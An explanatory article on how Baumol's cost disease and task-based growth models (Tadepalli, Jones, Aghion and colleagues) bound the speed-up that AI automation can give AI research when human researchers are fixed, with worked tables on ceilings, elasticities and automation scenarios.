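# Baumol's cost disease in AI research: when human researchers are the input that cannot grow

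## What is Baumol's cost disease, and how could it affect AI research?

Baumol's cost disease, or the Baumol effect, is the tendency of activities with slow productivity growth to take up a rising share of costs when people need them alongside activities with fast productivity growth. It is named after the American economist William Baumol, who used the idea in the 1960s to explain why theatres, colleges and city governments kept getting more expensive relative to factory goods. Economists have begun to apply the same reasoning to AI research, where AI systems now do part of the work. AI makes some research tasks very cheap, but others still need people. If research cannot do without those tasks, people's time may limit how fast it advances, however good AI gets at the rest.

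### Baumol's argument in numbers

Baumol (1967), in *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth*, divided the economy into two kinds of activity. In "progressive" activities, innovation and machinery steadily raise output per hour. In the others, productivity rises only occasionally because the labour is more or less the product itself. His extreme case was live music. A half-hour horn quintet takes two and a half hours of musicians' time, and audiences don't want a faster version. Someone buying an air conditioner doesn't care how many hours went into making it.

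Suppose an economy has 100 workers, half of them making watches and half giving recitals. Each worker makes one watch or gives one recital a day and earns $100 a day, so a watch and a recital both cost $100. Then watchmakers become able to make two watches a day. Their pay rises with their output to $200, and concert halls have to match it or lose their musicians to the watch factory. A watch still costs $100, but a recital now costs $200 because a musician still gives only one a day.

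What happens next depends on the buyers. If they still want one recital for every watch, some watchmakers have to become musicians. About 67 musicians and 33 watchmakers now turn out 67 of each product, and recitals take two thirds of total cost, up from half. Productivity doubled in half of the economy, yet total output rose by only a third. Further doublings help less and less:

| Doublings of watch productivity | Cost of a recital | Share of cost going to recitals | Recitals (and watches) per day | Output gain from the latest doubling |
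|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 | 50% | 50 | – |
| 1 | $200 | 67% | 67 | 33% |
| 2 | $400 | 80% | 80 | 20% |
| 3 | $800 | 89% | 89 | 11% |
| 10 | $102,400 | 99.9% | 99.9 | 0.1% |

Output can never pass 100 of each, because 100 musicians can give only 100 recitals, however productive the watch factory becomes. Baumol proved more generally that if the labour force and the slow sector's productivity stay constant, and people keep the two outputs in proportion, growth falls towards zero.

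The result depends on that insistence, because a slow activity takes over the budget only if demand for it holds up as its price rises. If buyers instead spend half their money on each product whatever the prices, 50 workers stay in each trade and recitals stay at half of total costs. Watch output keeps doubling, so recitals become a vanishing fraction of what the economy makes. Baumol also worked through this case and gave real examples. Grand houses that needed large staffs had virtually disappeared, and fine handmade pottery survived as a prestige product that earned its makers little. Higher education, by contrast, absorbed a growing share of families' income because they kept paying the larger fees.

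### From concerts to research

Baumol and Wolff applied the argument to research in *Feedback from productivity growth to R & D* (1983). Baumol described the resulting loop in a book chapter a few years later, *Information Technology and the Service Sector*. Research raises productivity across the economy. Higher productivity elsewhere then raises the relative price of research, because much of research is what Baumol called handicraft, work that is hard to do with less labour. Firms respond by buying less research than they otherwise would, and productivity growth slows. The relative price of research then rises more slowly, demand recovers, and the loop starts again.

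Baumol thought that this could make growth oscillate or, at worst, stop. His evidence was thin. He pointed to the sharp yearly swings in American productivity growth between 1884 and 1969 and suggested that the loop might partly explain them, but he did not show that it did.

Baumol, Blackman and Wolff (1985), in *Unbalanced Growth Revisited*, studied activities that combine a fast-improving input with a stagnant one. Such an activity improves quickly at first, while the fast-improving input makes up most of its cost. As that input gets cheaper, the stagnant one makes up more of the budget, and the activity's overall productivity growth slows toward that of the stagnant input. They called this "asymptotic stagnancy". Computing was a striking example. Hardware prices collapsed during the 1970s, and by the estimates they drew on, the share of computing budgets spent on handicraft work, chiefly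 writing software, rose from perhaps 20% to some 80% in a decade. Halving the price of hardware cuts the cost of the same computing by 40% when hardware is 80% of the budget, but by only 10% when it is 20%.

Writing software was the stagnant input in that example, but it is now one of the things AI does best. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the AI company Anthropic showing that AI wrote only a few per cent of the code the company approved in January 2025, and more than 80% by May 2026. Baumol argued in 1967 that an activity's technological structure, rather than historical accident, determines whether its productivity grows quickly or slowly. Software is a fairly clean counterexample. The cost disease describes what happens while a task stays stagnant, but it doesn't predict how long the task will stay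 that way.

### What goes into AI research

AI research here means the work of making better AI systems, which includes inventing training methods, preparing data, writing and speeding up code, running trials and deciding what to try next. It is a mixed activity of the kind Baumol and his co-authors had in mind, but with more inputs. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a study led by an economist at the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) distinguish four: people, the AI systems that do research tasks, the chips that run those systems, and the chips used for experiments. Training compute and data also matter, since they help determine how capable the next model is.

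Human researchers still set much of the direction of AI research, and the usual example of what AI lacks is "taste", the sense of which ideas are worth trying. AI systems do a fast-growing share of the rest. According to Anthropic's figures, which Chan and colleagues also cite, the share of the company's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August 2026.

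The amount of work AI systems supply depends on how many chips are available and how efficiently the software uses them. This supply, measured in researcher-equivalents, is called effective compute. If a company's chips do the work of 10,000 researchers and a software improvement halves the computing needed per task, the same chips can then do the work of 20,000. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI matches expert researchers at running costs like today's, one leading company's chips could do the work of at least millions of top researchers. Such companies now employ thousands of researchers.

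Experiment compute is the chip time spent on trial training runs and tests of new ideas. AI researchers need it just as human researchers do, but a chip cannot do a trial run and run an AI researcher at the same time, so the two uses compete.

Counting in researcher-equivalents, as the standard growth model does, treats research labour as one pool. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026), an economist at the research organisation GovAI, points out that this implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds that implausible, and instead breaks research into tasks that AI either can or cannot do. The fraction AI can do is the automated share, α. The remaining 1 − α are human-only tasks, which no amount of AI labour can complete.

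### Complements and two elasticities

Two things are complements when more of one does little good without more of the other, as with bicycle frames and wheels. They are substitutes when one can readily replace the other, as with butter and margarine. The elasticity of substitution measures this as the percentage by which people increase their use of one thing, relative to the other, when its relative price falls by 1%.

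Suppose AI halves the cost of writing research code relative to the cost of designing experiments. If the elasticity of substitution between the two is zero, a laboratory uses the same amount of code per experiment designed, and its spending on code halves relative to its spending on design. At 0.5, it uses about 41% more code per experiment, but relative spending on code still falls by 29%. At one, it uses twice as much code per experiment, and the split of spending stays the same. At two, it uses four times as much, and code takes a larger share of the budget. Buyers who want exactly one recital per watch have an elasticity of zero, and buyers who always split their money evenly have an elasticity of one. The cost disease occurs at elasticities below one, where spending shifts toward the input that has become relatively more expensive.

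The task elasticity, σ, measures how easily one research task can substitute for another, whoever does them. It is low if a lot of well-written code barely makes up for badly chosen experiments, and higher if testing a thousand mediocre ideas is nearly as good as testing one excellent idea. Tasks with an elasticity well below one are strong complements.

The labour–compute elasticity measures how easily computing power can replace research labour. For example, a company short of experts might use its chips to try thousands of settings for a training run instead of asking someone to reason out a good one. Whether one research task can make up for another is a separate question.

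The elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, can be very different from the elasticity between total effective compute and the whole human team. In Tadepalli's model, tasks are complements, but AI and people are perfect substitutes within every task that AI can do. Compute can also replace people when AI learns a task it could not do before, which σ does not describe. Tadepalli shows that the two elasticities are equal if the automated share of tasks stays fixed and AI labour is plentiful enough that researchers do none of the automated tasks.

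The match holds for compute that runs AI researchers, but attempts to measure substitution inside AI companies have looked at experiment compute, so an estimate of one may not apply to the other. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much compute companies use to run AI for research.

### The software intelligence explosion and the fixed team

Chan and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" to mean an acceleration in which AI-driven research produces years of advances in months or less. In the software-driven version, the gains come only from better algorithms, data and code. Tadepalli defines a software intelligence explosion as a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress with chips and human labour fixed, so each advance has to make the next one come faster.

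There are two reasons to leave out growth in outside inputs such as chips and new staff. The first is that these inputs grow slowly. A company can put a better model to work on research almost at once, but new chips require factories and construction that take years, which is why Tadepalli holds the chip supply fixed. Expert researchers also take a long time to train. The second is that if a company keeps hiring while its AI improves, an acceleration might come from the hiring, and nobody could tell whether the loop between AI and AI research would have kept going by itself. Cunningham and colleagues therefore include constant outside inputs, among them human labour, in their definition of self-sustaining acceleration. Real AI companies do not have a fixed headcount, and their staff numbers have grown fast.

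The cost disease argument depends heavily on the assumption that the number of human researchers stays fixed. If AI could do every research task, adding a few thousand people to millions of AI researchers would hardly matter. But while some tasks can only be done by humans, people are the input that sets the limit, like the 100 musicians, and doubling the staff would double that limit. Baumol's result about vanishing growth also assumed a constant labour force.

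Some analyses of the explosion pass over this stage. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* starts from AI that can replace every human researcher at an AI company, and by then the cost disease has no human-only tasks to act on. The argument is about the stretch before that point, which might be short or might never end. It runs as follows:

1. AI makes some research tasks cheap and abundant, while other tasks still need people.
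2. Research tasks are strong complements, so plenty of AI work barely makes up for a shortage of human work.
3. The number of researchers stays fixed, so human-only tasks take a growing share of cost and hold research output under a ceiling, and AI progress cannot keep accelerating.

The third step doesn't follow from the first two alone. A fixed ceiling would stop an acceleration, but the ceiling rises each time AI takes over a task from people, and if that happens fast enough, it may never limit progress for long. Chan and colleagues take roughly this view. They list four frictions: hard-to-automate tasks, diminishing returns, limits on compute and data, and slow processes such as long training runs. They think rapid automation could overcome the first, but acknowledge that nobody has good data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how tightly those tasks would constrain progress.

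## How much can a fixed team speed up when only some of its tasks are automated?

Suppose AI can do 90% of the tasks in the work of a team of 100 researchers and never learns the other 10%. If the task elasticity σ is 0.5, the team's output can rise at most a hundredfold, however many AI researchers it runs. Tadepalli derives the formula behind this limit for any automated share and any elasticity below one, assuming only a rule for combining tasks and a sensible division of labour.

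### Adding up the tasks

Tadepalli treats research as a long list of equally important tasks, and research output as a kind of average of the effort spent on each. Because the tasks are complements, the average is weighted toward those that get the least effort, and σ determines how strongly. A surplus of code therefore can't fully make up for a shortage of good experiments, as it could in an ordinary average. At σ = 0, output equals the effort on the most neglected task. At σ = 0.5, output is the harmonic mean, which is one divided by the average of one over each task's effort. The harmonic mean of 1 and 1,000 is about 2.

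Effort here means the number of researchers on a group of tasks divided by the group's share of the list. A hundred people spread over the whole list put an effort of 100 into each task, so the unaided team's output is 100, or L for a team of L people. If the same hundred people work on only a tenth of the list, they put an effort of 1,000 into each of those tasks.

Now let AI do a share α of the tasks, with effective compute worth X researchers. The team gets the most output like this:

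1. All the AI work goes to the automated tasks, since it achieves nothing on the others. An even spread is best, because a neglected task pulls the average down by more than a favoured one lifts it. Each automated task receives X/α.
2. The researchers leave the automated tasks and spread evenly over the human-only ones. Each of those receives L/(1 − α).
3. Output R is the average over the two groups, weighted by their shares of the list, α and 1 − α.

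At σ = 0.5 this comes to

R = 1 / (α²/X + (1 − α)²/L)

and for any σ between zero and one it is

R = [α^(1/σ) · X^((σ − 1)/σ) + (1 − α)^(1/σ) · L^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

With L = 100, α = 0.9 and X = 10,000, each automated task gets an effort of about 11,100 and each human-only task gets 1,000. The two terms in the denominator are 0.000081 and 0.0001. One divided by their sum is about 5,525, or 55 times what the team produced alone.

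Step 2 makes sense only if there is enough AI to put at least as much effort into each automated task as people put into each of theirs. In the example, this requires X to be at least 900. When X is lower, output is higher if researchers also work on the automated tasks until every task gets the same effort, and output is then L + X. In this range, an extra AI researcher adds as much as an extra person, so there is no cost disease.

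| Effective compute (X) | Research output | Times the unaided team | Human share of cost | Gain from one more researcher | Gain from one more unit of X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 900 | 1,000 | 10 | 10% | 1 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 1,099 | 11 | 11% | 1.2 | 0.98 |
| 10,000 | 5,525 | 55 | 55% | 31 | 0.25 |
| 100,000 | 9,251 | 93 | 93% | 86 | 0.007 |
| 1,000,000 | 9,920 | 99 | 99% | 98 | 0.00008 |

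The cost shares assume that a company pays for each input according to its marginal product, the output added by the last unit of that input. The human share falls from 100% to 10% while AI is scarce, then rises back to 99%. An early fall in the human share therefore doesn't rule out cost disease later.

A human researcher's marginal product rises from 1 unit of output at the start to about 98 at X = 1,000,000, because an extra person relieves the shortage that limits output. A second million AI researchers would add only 40 units in total. Laboratories would therefore offer much higher pay to hire one more human researcher, and if the total number of human researchers can't grow, this competition raises salaries. Researchers without a rival offer might gain much less.

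Once the researchers have left the automated tasks, from X = 900 in this table, the human share of cost equals the percentage of the hundredfold limit that the team has reached. This holds only at σ = 0.5. In general, the human share equals the fraction of the limit reached, raised to the power (1 − σ)/σ. For a team halfway to its limit, people would account for about 64% of costs at σ = 0.61 but only about 20% at σ = 0.3. So when tasks are very strong complements, a company could be running into its limit while people were still a small share of its costs.

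### The ceiling

As X grows, the term α²/X shrinks toward zero. What remains is L/(1 − α)², which is 10,000 in the example. In the general formula X has a negative exponent, so its term vanishes too, and the rest simplifies to the ceiling:

L(1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

The ceiling depends on the number of researchers, the share of tasks they still have to do, and σ, but not on effective compute. Doubling the team doubles the ceiling. The next table gives the ceiling as a multiple of the unaided team's output.

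| Automated share (α) | σ = 0 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2.7 | 4 | 5.9 |
| 90% | 10 | 27 | 100 | 367 |
| 99% | 100 | 720 | 10,000 | 134,000 |

Tadepalli uses σ = 0.61 as a baseline, while Jones and Tonetti (2026) use 0.3 in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, a study of American growth. Which value describes AI research is a separate, empirical question. The choice between 0.3 and 0.61 changes the ceiling by a factor of about two at α = 50% and nearly 190 at α = 99%. If σ reached one, there would be no ceiling, and unlimited work on any one group of tasks would produce unlimited output.

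The ceiling alone is a poor guide to a team's output, because approaching it can take very many AI researchers. At σ = 0.5, going from 90% to 99% automation raises the ceiling from 100 times the unaided output to 10,000 times. But the output of a team with 10,000 AI researchers would rise only from 55 times to 101 times the unaided level, because the AI researchers would have more tasks to cover and would become the scarce input. Reaching half of the new ceiling would take about 980,000 of them. That number isn't absurd, since it is roughly the scale Chan and colleagues have in mind when they talk about one company's chips doing the work of millions.

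### Amdahl's law

Computer scientists have long known the case σ = 0. Gene Amdahl, a computer architect, set out in 1967 the argument behind the law that now carries his name. Suppose a fraction p of a program's work can run on many processors at once, while the rest has to run in sequence. With N processors the program runs

1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)

times as fast as it does on one. However large N gets, the speed-up never passes 1/(1 − p).

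The same arithmetic applies to a research project. Suppose a project takes a researcher ten days, nine of them on tasks that AI can speed up. If AI makes those tasks nine times as fast, the project takes two days. If AI makes them instant, the project takes one day, and the researcher has become ten times as productive. More AI can't shorten the day spent on the other tasks as long as every project needs the same quantity of every task, which is what σ = 0 means. This limit of ten is the ceiling for 90% automation in the first column of the table.

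Amdahl's program runs its two parts in turn, so each extra processor still helps slightly as the speedup nears its limit. In Tadepalli's model, AI and people work at the same time. At σ = 0, the team of 100 would reach its tenfold limit at X = 900, and any further AI researchers would add nothing.

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) models how much human effort AI-assisted work needs. Its model reduces to Amdahl's equation, with AI agents as the processors and the new part of a job, which needs human thought, as the sequential part. The paper also raises the standard counterargument, Gustafson's law (1988), under which people with more processors take on bigger problems instead of finishing the old ones sooner. With AI, that means using agents to do more routine work in the same time.

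When σ is above zero, a research team stops following the fixed recipe and runs many more trials for each idea. The extra trials help less than better ideas would, but they still raise the ceiling on the team's speedup at 90% automation from ten times at σ = 0 to a hundred times at σ = 0.5.

Amdahl's law also assumes a fixed split between the two parts. *Modernizing Amdahl's Law* (2026) lists this among the assumptions that no longer hold for modern computers, which mix many kinds of specialised hardware. The corresponding assumption in research is that α is constant, but the ceiling on the speedup rises whenever AI learns a new task.

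### If the freed researchers stay put

The estimates so far rest on the strong assumption that everyone moves to the human-only tasks as soon as AI can do the rest. At 90% automation and σ = 0.5, this assumption makes the speedup ten times larger.

Before AI arrives, the 100 researchers spread their time evenly across the tasks, so the tenth of the tasks that only humans can do gets the work of ten people. When AI takes over the rest, the other 90 researchers move to the human-only tasks. If those 90 lack the skills for this work, the team is in effect a team of ten. Ten people with unlimited AI can produce 100 times what they could alone, which is 1,000 units, or only ten times the original team's output.

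If nobody moves to the tasks that aren't automated, the team's output can rise to at most [1/(1 − α)]^(σ/(1 − σ)) times its unaided level. At σ = 0 that limit is exactly one, so unlimited AI on 90% of the tasks doesn't raise output at all, because the same ten people are still doing the same amount of the remaining work, which every project needs.

Jones and Tonetti derive this formula in a more general form. Their question is what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at some set of tasks and nothing else changed. If those tasks make up a share s of total cost, output rises by a factor of

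[1/(1 − s)]^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software is about 2% of American GDP, so making it infinitely productive would raise GDP by about 2% at σ = 0.5 and by less than 1% at σ = 0.3. If AI made all cognitive work infinitely productive, estimated at a third of GDP, the gain would be 50% at σ = 0.5 and just under 20% at σ = 0.3.

These small numbers rest on the assumption that nothing else changes, so the labour freed by automation does no other useful work. Elsewhere in the same paper, Jones and Tonetti let labour concentrate on the remaining tasks, and the exponent becomes 1/(1 − σ), as in Tadepalli's ceiling. Neither version is a mistake, but using the infinite-automation formula as the limit on what AI can do for a research team assumes that the people it frees can't do useful work elsewhere.

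Once the researchers have moved, the formula also gives the remaining distance to the ceiling if s is the share of research costs that goes to AI today. In the worked example at X = 10,000, AI takes 45% of costs, and 1/(1 − 0.45) is about 1.8, which is the ratio of the 100-times ceiling to the 55-times speedup. This calculation needs a value for σ but no estimate of the automated share, which is an advantage because cost shares are easier to observe than the fraction of tasks that AI can do.

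Amdahl's limit of 1/(1 − α) holds at σ = 0 if researchers switch tasks and at σ = 0.5 if they don't. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones 2025) describes Amdahl's law as the harmonic mean, which is σ = 0.5, because the paper averages the speeds of parts of a system that each keep to one task. (This is Benjamin Jones of Northwestern University, not the Charles Jones of Jones and Tonetti.)

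Real teams are somewhere in between. If the 90 freed researchers are half as good at the human-only tasks as the ten who already do them, the team has the equivalent of 55 people on those tasks, and its output can rise to at most 5.5 times the unaided level. If they are a tenth as good, the limit is 1.9 times.

There is some evidence that researchers are less effective after switching to unfamiliar work. In *AI in Research & Development*, a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Jones (2026) described work finding that the further scientists and inventors move from their usual subject, the less impact their next paper or patent tends to have. This penalty was steeper in the 2010s than in the 1970s. The work covered moves between subjects, and the penalty for moving between tasks could be smaller or larger. An engineer who switches from debugging to designing experiments stays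 in the same field but may lack the judgement the new task needs.

Jones also gave that audience an illustration. If half of all research tasks become infinitely productive and the other half stay at one, the harmonic mean is two. He had said earlier in the talk that automation lets researchers concentrate on fewer tasks. With that effect included, a team that automates half its tasks speeds up by a factor of four.

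### The marginal returns to intelligence

Jones's 2025 paper is about research in general, from cancer drugs to software. He argues that predicting what AI will do for a field requires assumptions about the share of research tasks AI can do, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks between tasks are (σ). His model is close to Tadepalli's, except that "machines" include microscopes and particle accelerators as well as AI. Jones also fixes the research budget rather than the number of researchers, so a laboratory can hire more people if it spends less on machines.

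Jones borrows the phrase "marginal returns to intelligence" from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who suggested in 2024 that people should ask how much being smarter helps with a given task. Jones calculates that when machines become slightly more productive, research speeds up by the percentage gain in their productivity times their share of spending. Labour takes about two thirds of research spending in the United States and other rich countries, which leaves at most a third for machines, so making them 1% more productive speeds up research by at most about 0.33%. The gain from each further 1% shrinks as machines improve, because their share of spending falls.

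The rule also holds for a fixed team. In the worked example, 1% more effective compute raises output by 0.89% at X = 1,000, by 0.45% at X = 10,000, and by less than 0.01% at X = 1,000,000.

For large improvements, Jones works through cases with σ = 0.5 in which machines initially do half of all research tasks and take a third of the spending. If the machines became infinitely productive at the tasks they already do, research would go 2.25 times as fast. If AI did only half of the machines' tasks, and equipment such as microscopes did the rest without improving, infinitely productive AI would make research only 1.44 times as fast. In AI research, experiment compute is an equipment cost, like the microscopes.

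Widening the range of automated tasks matters more. If the machines are infinitely productive and also take over a quarter of what people now do, research goes 4 times as fast. If they take over 90%, it goes 225 times as fast.

These figures are too high for a team that can't hire. As machines become infinitely productive, spending on them falls to nothing, and Jones's laboratory uses the money to employ half as many researchers again. Without those hires, each figure for infinitely productive machines across the board drops by a third:

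| What machines can do | Speed-up on a fixed budget | Speed-up with a fixed team |
|---|---|---|
| Infinitely productive at their present tasks | 2.25 | 1.5 |
| The same, and also a quarter of the present human tasks | 4 | 2.7 |
| The same, and also 90% of the present human tasks | 225 | 150 |

Automating more tasks without making the machines more productive also brings only a modest gain. If machines took over every human task but stayed as productive as they are now, research would go 2.25 times as fast, because in Jones's starting case machines are only four times as cost-effective as people at the tasks they already do.

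Jones then asks what would make research ten times as fast, his threshold for "transformative" AI. At σ = 0.5, AI has to take over about half of the tasks that people now do, and below that share no amount of machine intelligence is enough. If AI takes over 60% of them, the machines need to be about a hundred times as productive as they are today, and at 80% about ten times. A team that can't hire has to hand over about 61% of these tasks before a tenfold speedup is possible.

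Amodei pictures a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", with millions of AI systems working at 10 to 100 times human speed. Jones argues that they would speed up research less than tenfold if more than half of human research tasks were beyond their reach. He expects this to vary a lot by field. Nearly all the work in pure mathematics or software design is thinking, so very capable AI could multiply progress enormously, while drug development and particle physics depend heavily on experiments.

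Both models count an AI that does a task superbly the same as a large supply of adequate work on that task. Tadepalli concedes that this leaves out one of the main routes to an intelligence explosion in other forecasts, in which AI becomes far better than any person at choosing research directions. In the model, such an AI relieves only the shortage of good choices. But if it chose so well that a team needed a tenth as many experiments and a tenth as much human time to interpret them, it would also reduce the team's other work, and the model's ceiling on the speedup would be too low.

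## What do growth models predict as more of research is automated?

A team whose automated share stays at 90% runs into a ceiling. If the share keeps rising, so does the ceiling, and a fixed number of researchers can keep up steady progress for as long as AI takes over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year and there are enough machines to do them. This result comes from economists who study whole economies. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, set out the main cases. Jones and Tonetti later fitted a related model to American data and found that growth would speed up, but slowly. (The two Joneses of 2019 are Benjamin, who wrote on AI in research and development, and Charles, Tonetti's co-author.)

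### How ideas accumulate

Aghion and colleagues describe technology as a stock of ideas, A. The number of new ideas each year is

A^φ × R

Research output R follows the same formula as for a single team, with the stock of machines K in place of effective compute X. The exponent φ is positive if old ideas help researchers find new ones, and negative if the easy ideas have already been found and the rest are harder to find.

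The stock of ideas, A, grows at a percentage rate of R divided by A^(1 − φ), where R is research output. If φ is below one, R has to keep growing to hold that rate steady. Jones and Tonetti use a pessimistic value, φ = −2. At that value, each doubling of A cuts the number of new ideas from a given R to a quarter, and R must be eight times as large to produce the same percentage growth.

Machines accumulate. The economy turns part of each year's output into new machines, so K grows as the economy does.

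### What happens if automation stops, continues or finishes

Suppose AI takes over some research tasks and automation then stops. At σ = 0.5, raising the automated share from 50% to 60% raises the ceiling on research output by 56%, since (0.5/0.4)² is 1.56. Research output climbs toward the new ceiling, and ideas come faster. Then ideas get harder to find, and growth falls back to its old rate. At φ = −2, the stock of ideas ends up about 16% larger than it would have been. A single round of automation raises growth permanently only if φ is exactly one.

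Now let AI take over a constant fraction x of the human-only tasks every year. The ceiling grows at a rate of

x/(1 − σ)

At σ = 0.5, automating 10% of the remaining tasks a year therefore makes the team's effective number of researchers grow by about 20% a year. This number measures the output the team could reach with unlimited machines. Half of the growth comes from concentration, because the same people can put more effort into each of the fewer tasks left to them. The other half comes from human-only tasks becoming a smaller share of all tasks, so that a shortage of work on them reduces total output less. These rates compound continuously; with a single round of automation at the end of each year, growth would be 23%. A hundred researchers starting with no automation could do the work of about 740 after ten years, when 37% of tasks would still need people, and of about 5,500 after twenty,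 when 14% would.

Even at σ = 0, effective researchers would grow by 10% a year. Strong complementarity between tasks slows this kind of growth but doesn't stop it as long as automation continues.

In the example, the stock of machines also has to grow by more than 20% a year. Otherwise machines become the scarce input, and the rising human ceiling no longer sets the limit. In the 2019 model, capital grows in step with ideas when the population is constant, and ideas grow at 20%/(1 − φ), which is above 20% only if φ is positive. If φ is negative, machines fall behind and growth fades, even though AI is still taking over tasks. Jones and Tonetti's model avoids this problem because new ideas also make each machine more productive.

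If AI can do every research task, human researchers drop out of the formula and the number of new ideas becomes K × A^φ. More ideas raise output, higher output pays for more machines, and the machines find more ideas. Aghion and colleagues show that, for any positive φ, this makes income infinite by a finite date. In a simplified version without capital, that date is 1/(φg) years away, where g is today's growth rate. With φ = 0.5, that is 100 years if growth starts at 2% and 10 years if it starts at 20%. Income can't actually become infinite, so the model must leave something out, but it does predict that each doubling of income takes less time than the one before.

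Full automation doesn't guarantee any of this. If φ is negative, growth slows even with AI doing all the research, which Aghion and colleagues compare to replacing the fishermen when the pond is running out of fish. AI might also be able to do a task without improving it much. Computers have become about 100 billion times faster since the Second World War, while thermodynamics limits the efficiency of power plants. Companies may also stop paying for the human part of research if each invention is replaced almost at once, because nobody would earn much from any of them.

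### If σ is one or more

These results all assume σ is below one. At σ = 1, a single round of automation raises growth permanently, and runaway growth no longer requires full automation. For example, automating half of the tasks in both research and goods production would be enough if φ is 0.5 and output rises in proportion to ideas.

If σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is above one, human researchers aren't essential. Accumulating machines is then enough for runaway growth under fairly general conditions, even if AI never learns another task. This is one reason Aghion and colleagues give for treating σ below one as the natural case.

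The historical record seems to support them, at least for the economy as a whole. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a blog post by the managing editor of the journal that published Charles Jones's latest essay on AI, repeats his observation that a desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s. Yet American income per person has kept growing at about 2% a year. But Jones adds that growth might have slowed without all those inventions. Neither point is much evidence about σ inside an AI company.

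### The race between wider automation and cheaper machines

As AI takes over tasks, it is natural to expect the machines' share of costs to rise toward 100%. Aghion and colleagues show why it may not. The ratio of the machines' share of income to the human share is

(α/(1 − α))^(1/σ) × (K/L)^(−(1 − σ)/σ)

where L is now the number of people doing the work. Wider automation raises the first term. More machines per person lower the second, which is the cost disease at work.

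At σ = 0.5 the ratio is (α/(1 − α))² divided by K/L. Start with half the tasks automated and two machines per person, which gives machines a third of income. If automation widens to 60% and nobody builds more machines, their share jumps to 53%. If the number of machines doubles and automation stays where it was, it drops to 20%. When both happen at the right speeds, the shares don't move at all:

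| Machines per person (K/L) | Automated share (α) | Human share of tasks | Human share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 67% |
| 8 | 67% | 33% | 67% |
| 200 | 91% | 9% | 67% |
| 20,000 | 99% | 1% | 67% |
| 2,000,000 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 67% |

In the last row people do a thousandth of the tasks and still earn two thirds of all income.

The numbers in the table were chosen to keep the shares constant, but an economy can also reach constant shares without anyone aiming for them. Aghion and colleagues simulated an economy in which machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. The machines' share of income started at zero, rose, and settled at around a third. In the long run, that share depends on the ratio of the capital stock to yearly output, which a steady rate of investment determines. At σ = 0.5, for example, a capital stock worth three years of output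 gives machines a third of income.

This requires automation to be slow enough for investment to keep pace. If it isn't, the machines' share can go to 100%. The simulation also leaves out improvements to the machines themselves. With those included, there is usually no steady state, and growth, the machines' share, or both tend to rise over time. In 2019 Aghion and colleagues thought economists didn't know enough to say which side of the race would move faster.

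### Measuring past automation with ChatGPT

Jones and Tonetti tried to work out how much productivity growth comes from improvements in machines, improvements in people, and other sources such as a better allocation of resources. In their model, either people or machines can do each task, and firms use whichever is cheaper. To separate the sources of growth, they needed to know how much of the economy's work machines had taken over, which no statistical agency measures.

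One study used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate how much of the work in an industry has been automated. The tool listed 100 to 150 essential tasks, such as assembling engines and installing windshields in car manufacturing. All were tasks that people could in principle do and that existed both in 1950 and today. The tool then estimated how far firms had automated each task in each decade, and the study averaged the results. For American private business, the estimated automated share was 33% in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023, so machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year. In computers and electronics the rate was 4.2%.

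They also assumed that the tasks firms automate next have, on average, high labour costs. They based this on Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines tend to be good at what people find hard, such as inverting matrices, and bad at what people find easy, such as walking.

With σ = 0.3, they found that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks each was doing. Everything else combined contributed at most −0.1% a year, so better machines account for all of the 1.2% yearly productivity growth since 1950.

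Automating a task brings no gain at first, because a firm switches when the machine and the worker cost the same. But if both can do a job for $100 and the machine improves 3.6% a year faster than the worker, then after ten years the machine does the job for about $70 for every $100 the worker costs.

This is why the range of automated tasks matters so much in their accounts. They estimate that if that range had stayed fixed after 1950 while machines kept improving at the same pace, at least 87% of productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. The machines' share of income would have dropped to almost nothing instead of reaching 42%, so their improvements would have affected an ever smaller part of the economy.

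The 87% estimate is uncertain. It falls to 57% at σ = 0.1 and rises to 134% at σ = 0.5. A figure above 100% means productivity would have shrunk, and it requires people and everything else to have got worse by at least 0.9% a year for seven decades, which is hard to believe. The result also depends heavily on ChatGPT's estimates. If the true automation rate was half as high, the minimum gap between the improvement rates of machines and people falls from 3.6 points to 0.1, leaving almost no evidence that machines improved faster. Jones and Tonetti call the measurement "heroic" and plan to repeat it many times to check that the answers are consistent.

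### Two scenarios and three endings

Jones and Tonetti model the future by assuming that ideas improve machines and that firms automate a task once machines become good enough at it relative to wages. More automation then leads to more ideas, which lead to further automation. They simulate one scenario in which AI continues the pattern of private business since 1950, and another in which machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry.

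Each scenario can end in three ways: machines eventually do every task, 3% of tasks always need people, or the human share shrinks toward zero without reaching it. The table follows the full March 2026 paper, except for the growth and income figures, which come from the slides for Charles Jones's (2026) May presentation, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*.

| | AI continues the past | Every industry improves like computers |
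|---|---|---|
| Growth in 2040 | 2.3% a year | 13% a year |
| Income per person in 2040, against the old trend | 4% higher | 3.2 times as high |
| Ending: every task automated | Runaway growth, more than 75 years away | Infinite income before 2060 |
| Ending: human share shrinks toward zero | Growth climbs very slowly toward 19% a year | Infinite income before 2060 |
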